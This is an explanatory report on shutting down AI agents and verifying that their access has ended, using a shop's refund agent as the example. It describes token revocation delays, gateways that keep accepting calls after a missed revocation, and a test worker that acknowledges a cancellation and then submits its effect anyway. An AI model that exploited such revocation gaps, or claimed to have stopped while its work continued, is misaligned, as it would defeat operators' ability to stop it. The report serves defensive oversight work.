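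According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, revocation is meant to be nearly immediate but can take up to 15 minutes to spread, although rules about a user's network location apply at once. Revocation is therefore faster than waiting for a one-hour token to expire, but may be slower than waiting for a five-minute one. If a revocation event never arrives, a 28-hour token could work for much longer than an ordinary one.

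Continuous access evaluation is more limited for agents than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. It revokes access only when a service principal (the object a program signs in as) is disabled, deleted or found to be high-risk. It does not cover managed identities, which Azure creates and maintains for programs. The program must also request the feature, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026). If the refund agent used a service principal, disabling it could quickly end the agent's access to staff mailboxes through Graph, but not to customer records in another company's system.

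There is little independent evidence on the delays. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Fabian Bader's timing tests of 15 scenarios on Microsoft Graph. Some ordinary tokens also stopped working early, such as when an administrator disabled or deleted the account. Bader made only one series of measurements, which is too few to establish typical delays.

Access may continue even after a receiver acknowledges a revocation message. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent CAEP events to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver stored the event and reported success, but its gateways still accepted all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 sent to both groups.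 The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on a second set of machines. When the connection was working, the gateways accepted no calls.

About half of the calls were accepted, but that share reflects how the researchers divided the work, not how often messages fail in practice. They also note that no protocol can deliver a revocation to an unreachable gateway. A token's expiry or a missing heartbeat can still end access there, because neither requires a message to arrive.

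The Global Token Revocation draft, by Parecki, requires the authorisation server to revoke a user's refresh tokens but does not require it to revoke access tokens. The server's success code, 204, means only that revocation has begun. The server may send a Shared Signals message when it has finished.

The request names a user, so it cuts off more than the agent. If an employee had authorised the refund agent to read customer records, the employee's other programs would lose access to that system too. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Parecki published the latest revision in February 2026, and it expired in August. The IETF has archived it.

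### The cost of short lifetimes

If *N* agents each hold one token and renew it at the end of its lifetime *L*, the issuer receives on average

***N* / *L* renewals per unit of time**

For 10,000 agents with five-minute tokens, this is 10,000 / 300, or about 33 a second. With 60-minute tokens it is about 3. If the expiry times are evenly spread, the share of agents left without a token after an issuer outage of length *D* is

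**the smaller of *D* / *L* and 1**

| Token lifetime | Renewals per second for 10,000 agents | Average time left at shutdown | Agents without a token after 3 minutes' outage | After 10 minutes' outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33 | 2.5 minutes | 60% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 7.5 minutes | 20% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 2.8 | 30 minutes | 5% | 17% |

If the token issuer is down for longer than the token lifetime, every agent stops. If 10,000 agents renew five-minute tokens when one minute remains, none loses access in the first minute of an outage, but the issuer handles about 42 renewals a second instead of the 33 needed when tokens are renewed at expiry. If each agent needed separate tokens for five services, the issuer would handle about 167 requests a second even with renewal at expiry.

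The issuer may be busiest after the outage. If all 10,000 agents try again within ten seconds, it receives 1,000 requests a second, 30 times its usual load. Agents should wait for a random interval before retrying.

An average of 33 renewals a second is probably manageable. Deochake's test server verified more than 18,000 credentials a second on one desktop computer, although issuing a token can take more work than checking one. Reliability is more likely to be the constraint. Heartbeats require less signing, since one signature every ten seconds can serve all 10,000 agents, but the agents lose access after about 40 seconds without a heartbeat.

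The shop could set different token lifetimes for different tasks, such as five minutes for payments, where misuse is expensive, and 60 minutes for reading product descriptions.

### When a service cannot reach the issuer

A service that checks each token with the issuer needs a rule for when the issuer is unavailable. It can refuse requests until the issuer responds, or continue to accept tokens whose last known status was "active".

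The argument for refusing access is that the service cannot distinguish an accidental outage from an attack. If it continues to allow access, an intruder who can block its connection to the issuer can also prevent a revocation from reaching it. Deochake's design refuses for this reason, and treats an agent that cannot prove it still has permission as having none. Refusing a refund usually does little harm, because the shop can pay it later.

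The argument for continuing to accept tokens during a failure is that most tokens are legitimate at any given moment, and refusing them all would turn one failure into many. Some interruptions are also dangerous in themselves, such as stopping the agent that blocks suspicious payments.

A compromise is to keep accepting the token for a fixed grace period *g* after the cached status expires. This adds at most *g* to the revocation window and never extends access past the token's expiry. With the earlier example's one-minute propagation delay and five-minute cache, a ten-minute grace period raises the limit from 6 minutes to 16. The end of the grace period must be calculated from the last successful check. If each failed check restarted the grace period, a long outage could extend access until the token expired.

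The rule for an issuer outage can also depend on the action. The customer-records service could allow lookups for ten minutes but refuse changes, while the payment service refuses all requests. The operator needs another way to stop an agent during the outage, such as a block at the gateway, because the issuer may be unable to process a revocation.

### How widely operators use these designs

Astrix Research examined more than 5,200 MCP server implementations for a 2025 report and found that 53% relied on long-lived static API keys or tokens, according to @IT. Environment variables supplied 79% of the API keys. @IT adds that only a small share of servers used OAuth. These figures count implementations, so an abandoned hobby project counts as much as a server with thousands of users.

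A product may also support a standard without cutting off access when permission is revoked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends counting implementations that offer a protocol separately from those that pass tests, including one in which someone revokes permission during a long-running action. An optional feature may also be switched off. According to SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, customers of the identity-management company have to select a checkbox before its connector uses Microsoft's revocation events. Once they do, a long operation fails if someone disables the service principal while the operation is running.

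## How to verify that a stopped agent has no remaining access

After revoking the refund agent's credentials, an operator still needs to check whether the revocations worked. No single test can show this, because the operator can try only the routes they know about. Several ordinary checks together cover most of those routes, and researchers have proposed stricter rules for deciding when the evidence is enough.

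### Testing revoked credentials

The most direct check is to send a request with the revoked credential and see whether the service refuses it:

1. Keep one protected copy of each credential for testing. Otherwise, ending the agent's process may erase the only copy.
2. For every service that accepts the credential, choose a harmless request that the agent could make before the revocation, such as reading a test customer's record.
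3. Send the request with a different, valid credential. If this fails too, the service may simply be down, and a refusal would not show that the revocation worked.
4. Send the request with the revoked credential, and repeat it until the revocation window has passed.
5. Delete the test copy.

A request that only asks AWS who is calling can succeed even after an operator has blocked the role session, because the credentials still identify the caller. A better test is to try to read an order file that the agent could read before. Testing a refresh token by exchanging it for an access token is risky, because this creates another working credential if the revocation has failed. The operator can instead ask the issuer for the refresh token's status, if the issuer allows the operator to check that token.

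One refusal is weak evidence if a service runs on many servers that receive the revocation at different times. If a share *q* of requests would still succeed and each test reaches a server at random, the chance that *n* tests all miss the problem is

**(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

In one of Leon's trials, 5% of requests with a Google key still succeeded one minute after the key was deleted. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 95% of the time, and 20 tests would miss it 36% of the time. It takes 59 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Requests over the same connection may all reach the same server, so each test should open a new connection, and the tests should preferably come from several regions.

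If the shop has withdrawn only one delegation, some tokens should still work. In the earlier example, B and E should lose access under the VERA formula by Liu and colleagues. The operator would check that their tokens fail and that D's token from C still works.

### Checking logs, jobs and issuers

Credential tests cannot cover a token the operator has no copy of, or a job that needs no token from the agent. The following checks can reveal some of these tokens and jobs.

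| Check | Sign of remaining access | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search each service's logs for activity after the revocation | A successful request from the agent's identity or with one of its credentials | A thief who has not yet used a copy, requests that the service does not log, and entries that arrive late |
| List scheduled jobs, timers and queued messages | Work that the agent created or approved | Work that has already left the queue, and jobs that run under another identity |
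| List recent grants, keys and accounts | An entry that the agent, or anything it started, created | Credentials from an issuer that nobody checked |
| Look up the agent's identity at its issuer | An active identity, or a deleted one that an administrator can restore | Services that accept a signed token without asking the issuer, and access that belongs to another identity |

Refused requests in the logs can also show that someone or something still has a copy of a credential. If something tries the refund agent's token at 13:30, a leftover program or an intruder has a copy, even though the token no longer works. The operator should note the times of their own tests to avoid confusing them with these attempts.

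The operator needs to make each list at least twice, ideally with the final one after the last token has expired. If they list the shop's jobs at 12:10, and a leftover worker whose token lasts until 12:41 creates another job at 12:20, only a later list will show it. An empty queue also doesn't prove that no work remains. In the NATS test by Santos-Grueiro, the system correctly showed no waiting messages while an application still held one and could act on it.

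Whoever carried out the shutdown should not be the only one to check it. Lu proposes an independent verifier whose criteria and records are out of reach of both the agents and the shutdown software. The verifier records what it checked, the evidence and anything unresolved, and repeats the check if someone changes the relevant settings. Lu points out that it doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, because checking whether a process is still running doesn't require understanding the task. This applies only to narrow conditions like this one. A pass confirms only the conditions the verifier checked, so any access route that nobody thought of remains untested.

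### Why a successful revocation response is weak evidence

The response to a revocation request usually comes from the issuer or a server that relays messages, but access ends when the services that accept the credential start refusing it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide the path from the issuer or relay server to those services into six stages. In their system, gateways between agents and tools store each agent's permission and accept or refuse its calls.

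| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed message about it in a queue |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the permission and has returned a receipt |
| C5 | No call through any of the gateways has caused a forbidden effect during a fixed observation period |

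A success code from an OAuth server is evidence of C0 at most, and weak evidence even of that, because the server returns the same code for a token it doesn't recognise. Under the proposed contract, a revocation is complete for an observation period *W* only if

**C0 holds and, for every gateway *g*, both C4(*g*) and C5(*g*, *W*) hold**

The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they show only that the message is on its way. To prove that they are not enough, Liu and colleagues compare two situations in which every receiver has stored the revocation. In one, all the gateways then apply it. In the other, the message never reaches one gateway, which then accepts a call. An observer who sees only C0 to C3 cannot tell the two situations apart, so declaring the revocation complete would be a mistake in one of them.

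The researchers deliberately produced the second situation in their Keycloak experiment, described in the last section. The receiver that had lost contact with its gateways reached C3, but the gateways returned no receipts. The researchers inspected the files and database rows directly and confirmed that every call those gateways accepted had taken effect.

The same failure occurred with different enforcement software (Open Policy Agent) and with a live agent that chose its own calls. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to attempt ten tasks from a public benchmark, twice under each condition. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across its 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed files or databases. The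 agent made fewer calls when the gateways refused them partly because it tended to give up after a refusal. It completed only 4 of 60 runs across all conditions, so a more capable agent might behave differently.

A second delivery route may not fix such a failure. Keycloak can also hold revocation messages for receivers to collect, but it drops a message once a receiver acknowledges it. A gateway that missed the message then needs another source for it, unless the sender keeps it available until the gateways have confirmed receipt.

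### A monitor for the six stages

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies the contract. The operator first fixes the list of gateways, the calls to watch and the observation period, and nobody can change them afterwards. The monitor then returns one of four verdicts:

- **Complete:** every gateway has returned a receipt, the observation period has ended, and the evidence shows no allowed call or effect.
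- **Partial:** some gateways have not returned receipts.
- **Indeterminate:** the receipts are there, but evidence about effects is missing.
- **Violated:** a gateway allowed a call, or a forbidden effect occurred. A receipt that arrives later cannot remove this verdict.

The monitor gave the expected result in all 14 fault cases. The researchers also compared it with simpler rules on eight of them, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion marked all eight complete, so it was wrong seven times. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt was wrong five times because it ignored late effects and missing evidence. The monitor made no mistakes. The researchers chose these cases and made the comparison afterwards, so the counts show which errors are possible but not how common they are.

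Evaluating the evidence took about 25 milliseconds or less in 95% of assessments, even with 10,000 calls. Storing it took longer, about 3.8 seconds for receipts from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds for the results of 10,000 calls. Liu and colleagues suggest saving records in batches before using the monitor in production.

The verdict applies only to the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed. If the shop had a ninth, unlisted gateway, it could keep accepting the agent's calls while the monitor returned "complete". The monitor also relies on the evidence it is given for C0 to C2 and does not check those stages itself.

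### Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol

The monitor starts from a list of calls to watch. Zhu and Wang's proposed protocol instead follows the work an agent has set in motion, including queued jobs and messages between companies. It retires one root authority, the original grant from which the other permissions derive. In the shop's case, this is the refund agent's grant under epoch 7.

1. **Retire the epoch.** A ledger, which is a permanent record of grants, raises the epoch from 7 to 8. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge authority under epoch 7, but services may still accept work that it authorised earlier.
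2. **Freeze the list of endpoints.** In the same step, the ledger fixes the list of every service, agent platform and message channel that the old authority can reach. It also fixes the list of messages already sent under that authority.
3. **Install fences.** Each service on the list verifies the ledger's record and starts rejecting epoch 7 at its commit point. It must provide a receipt for every relevant effect that it accepted before its fence was in place.
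4. **Account for every carrier and every message in transit.** Each job, token, timer and reservation has to be finished, blocked, expired or moved to other authority. Each message has to have one recorded outcome.
5. **Move independently authorised work.** A job that has another valid source of authority can continue under that source.
6. **Combine signed reports.** Each service signs a report on its part of the list. If the reports are complete and agree, a verifier issues a certificate.

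The services belong to different companies, so their fences cannot all start when the ledger retires the epoch. Each service therefore uses the order of events in its own log to determine whether a request came before or after its fence. This avoids comparing clocks between companies.

### Accounting for messages in transit

Reports from individual services are not enough, because a message can be in transit between two of them. Suppose someone checks the shop's queue at 12:10 and finds nothing waiting to be sent. At 12:11, the queue sends a booking to the courier. At 12:12, before the booking arrives, someone checks the courier's inbox and finds it empty. Both checks are accurate, but the booking can still lead to a collection.

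The protocol gives each message a unique identifier and requires

***S* = *F* = *A***

where *S* is the set of messages that the services recorded as sent, *F* is the set that the ledger froze, and *A* is the set with a recorded outcome. A message's outcome can be that a listed service accepted it, that a fence rejected it, or that it passed an enforced deadline. If a service accepted it, the job it created also has to be accounted for.

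Comparing totals would miss some errors. If the services sent messages 1 and 2 and recorded outcomes for messages 1 and 3, both totals are two, but message 2 has no recorded outcome. In the booking example, the message sent at 12:11 under the old authority would not be in the set the ledger froze at 12:05, so the reports would not match and the verifier would not issue a certificate.

### Moving work to another source of authority

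Zhu and Wang record every combination of grants that would be enough to authorise a job, and which combination the job is using. If either the refund agent's grant *A* or the accounts team's grant *B* is enough, the combinations are {*A*} and {*B*}. If the job needs both, the only combination is {*A*, *B*}.

When the shop retires *A*, a job that can run under either *A* or *B* alone can continue under *B*, but it does not switch automatically. The system has to authorise the job again under *B* and replace the old authority in a single step. The job must perform the same operation within the same limits, and the system issues a single-use receipt for the change. A job that needs both *A* and *B* has to finish, expire or stop.

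This requirement prevents someone from keeping a job running just by relabelling it. The delegation graph determines which agents may continue, and the protocol checks whether work that began under the old authority can still have an effect.

### Three verdicts

The verifier examines the combined reports and returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that something can still act under the old authority, or that a service broke the rules by accepting its work after the fence |
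| Indeterminate | The verifier has found no such problem, but some evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory |
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and no listed service can accept anything more under the old authority |

A known problem settles the verdict even when other evidence is missing. For example, if one service reports a live job and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the job is live whatever the second service would have reported.

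Even when an agent is quiescent, a payment that a service accepted before it blocked the agent may still be on its way to the customer, and the shop may not be able to recover the money. A shared program may also still be running under someone else's authority.

Missing evidence that access has ended never counts as success, however long the operator waits or however often they retry. Neither a majority of positive reports nor the agent's own statement that it has stopped can replace that evidence. A silent service may have nothing left to do, or its connection may have failed while a job is still running. Treating silence as success would also give an intruder a reason to cut the connection. Santos-Grueiro's method for analysing services similarly returns "unsupported" when there is too little evidence to model a service.

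The drawback is that a single service that stays offline permanently prevents an operator from ever getting a certificate. The operator can isolate the service or escalate the case, but Zhu and Wang do not allow them to change the verdict to "quiescent".

### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the ledger and its fences on 17 cases. The main comparison used three setups, and in each one a separate worker process first scheduled an effect. In the first setup, the test program then only asked the worker to cancel. In the second, it retired the epoch before asking, and in the third, it retired the epoch and installed a fence before asking.

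 In all three versions, the worker acknowledged the cancellation and then submitted the effect anyway.

| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Late effect accepted in both |
| Epoch retired, but no fence | 1 | Late effect accepted, so "not quiescent" |
| Epoch retired and fence installed | 2 | Late effect rejected in both, then "quiescent" |
| A restart, and a process that had opened the ledger before the shutdown | 2 | Late effect rejected in both, then "quiescent" |
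| Work moved to another source of authority | 1 | "Quiescent" |
| Effects accepted before the fence, with receipts | 1 | "Quiescent" |
| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | "Not quiescent" |
| A service that nobody can inspect, or a missing fence | 2 | "Indeterminate" |
| Repeated or invalid requests to the ledger | 4 | Handled as the rules require |

All 17 cases matched the expected results. The worker followed the same sequence in the first three groups, so the comparison is evidence that the fence, not the timing of the cancellation, stopped the late effect.

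A separate checker, which shares no code with the ledger, agreed on all 17 cases. Zhu and Wang also gave it 44 altered records of the tests. They had recalculated each record's digital fingerprints to match the changes, so the checker could not rely on a mismatch and had to detect events that broke the rules, such as a message apparently sent after the ledger froze the list. It rejected all 44 records.

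The test involved no real provider. The worker was a real process, but its effects were harmless entries in a local ledger, and names such as MCP and OAuth only labelled kinds of simulated service. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and defined the expected results. The test therefore supports the claim that their software follows the protocol in these cases, but it provides no evidence that a payment company or cloud platform could supply the necessary reports.

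### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. For example, every new grant must pass through the ledger, every job must carry a complete record of its authority, and nobody can bypass a fence or forge a report. The ledger and the fences must also keep their records after a crash. To prove that a certificate will arrive, they also assume that services eventually respond and work eventually finishes.

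The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the list of endpoints is complete. If a listed service cannot install a fence, the verdict is "indeterminate" and the operator knows which service to check, but a missing service has no effect on the verdict. Suppose the shop forgets to list the courier, whose authorisation server gave the sub-agent a token at 11:55. Every listed service could return a satisfactory report and the verifier could issue a certificate backed by a valid proof, while the sub-agent continued to book collections until 19:55.

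An operator can look for omissions by comparing the list with network logs, suppliers' invoices and issuers' records. If every agent must use one gateway to reach outside services, the gateway's list of permitted addresses covers all their direct connections, but not what those services do next, such as passing a job to another company.

### Services that nobody can certify

The protocol can't certify a service that has no reliable way to query its remaining work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove this by imagining two versions of such a service, one with no work left and one with a delayed callback that will make a payment tomorrow. Both look the same from outside. A verifier that answers "quiescent" is wrong about the second version, and one that never gives that answer fails to recognise the first. The service has to provide more evidence, because even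 a better verifier couldn't tell the two versions apart.

What counts as enough evidence depends on the service:

| Kind of service | What it has to supply |
|---|---|
| Agent task through MCP or A2A | The task's final status, an account of any work it passed on, and a fence where its effects occur |
| Credential issuer | Confirmation of the revocation, a limit on how long it takes to spread, and an account of tokens derived from the credential |
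| Queue or scheduler | A check on the epoch of incoming work, a record with no gaps, and the outcome of every message it accepted |
| Payment or reservation service | A check before it commits, and a receipt showing either the final result or that nothing happened |

An operator could use this list when choosing suppliers, since such evidence is hard to obtain for the first time during an emergency. If a service has no fence, a gateway under the shop's control could supply one, provided the service accepts requests only through that gateway. The gateway could not account for work the service had already accepted.

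A separate program can check the evidence once someone has collected it. Zhu and Wang describe one from Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a RISU Institute technical note on decommissioning agents. This closure verifier, part of a framework called Bounded Agent Closure, compares evidence about an agent's authority, running work, commitments and operational state with a stated definition of what must have ended. It does not retire the agent's authority or install fences, so Zhu and Wang regard it as a complement to their protocol.

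### Verdicts for the refund agent

Suppose the shop applies the protocol to the refund agent, which it has not restored, and reviews the evidence at 15:30. The operator raised the epoch to 8 at 12:05, and staff approved the £40 refund again at 15:00.

| Service | Evidence at 15:30 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | The gate rejects epoch 7 and has supplied receipts for the refunds it accepted earlier | Quiescent |
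| Customer records | The company confirms that no tokens or unfinished requests remain for the agent or its sub-agent, and its service now rejects the old authority | Quiescent |
| Order files on AWS | The rule that blocks the session is in place and test requests fail, but the shop has no confirmation that the rule has reached every service | Indeterminate |
| Google's Gemini service | Every test since 12:10 has failed, but the shop has no confirmed limit on how long the key's deletion takes to spread | Indeterminate |
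| Courier | The sub-agent's token is valid until 19:55 | Not quiescent |

The overall verdict is "not quiescent" because of the courier's token. The two refunds waiting for the nightly job don't affect the verdict, because the gate will reject the £90 refund and the £40 refund now depends on the staff's approval.

At 16:00, the courier confirms only that it received the shop's request to cancel the token, so the verdict stays the same. At 16:20, it confirms that the token no longer works but does not mention existing bookings. The overall verdict becomes "indeterminate", because the shop knows of nothing that can still act but cannot rule out an existing booking.

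At 17:00, the courier finds a provisional booking that its system will turn into a paid collection at 18:00 without rechecking the sub-agent's authority. The verdict goes back to "not quiescent". The shop has the booking cancelled, and the courier supplies a receipt and confirms that it has no other work from the sub-agent and will accept none under the old authority. The courier's part is now quiescent, but the overall verdict is "indeterminate" because of AWS and Google.

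The AWS session expires at 21:00, which can settle the AWS verdict if AWS also accounts for any requests it accepted before then. The Google key has no expiry date, so its verdict will not change without more evidence from Google. After several hours of failed tests, the shop could reasonably decide that the remaining risk is small, especially as the longest delay in Leon's tests was about 23 minutes. It should record that it accepted this risk, along with the evidence and the name of whoever made the decision, and leave the verdict as "indeterminate".
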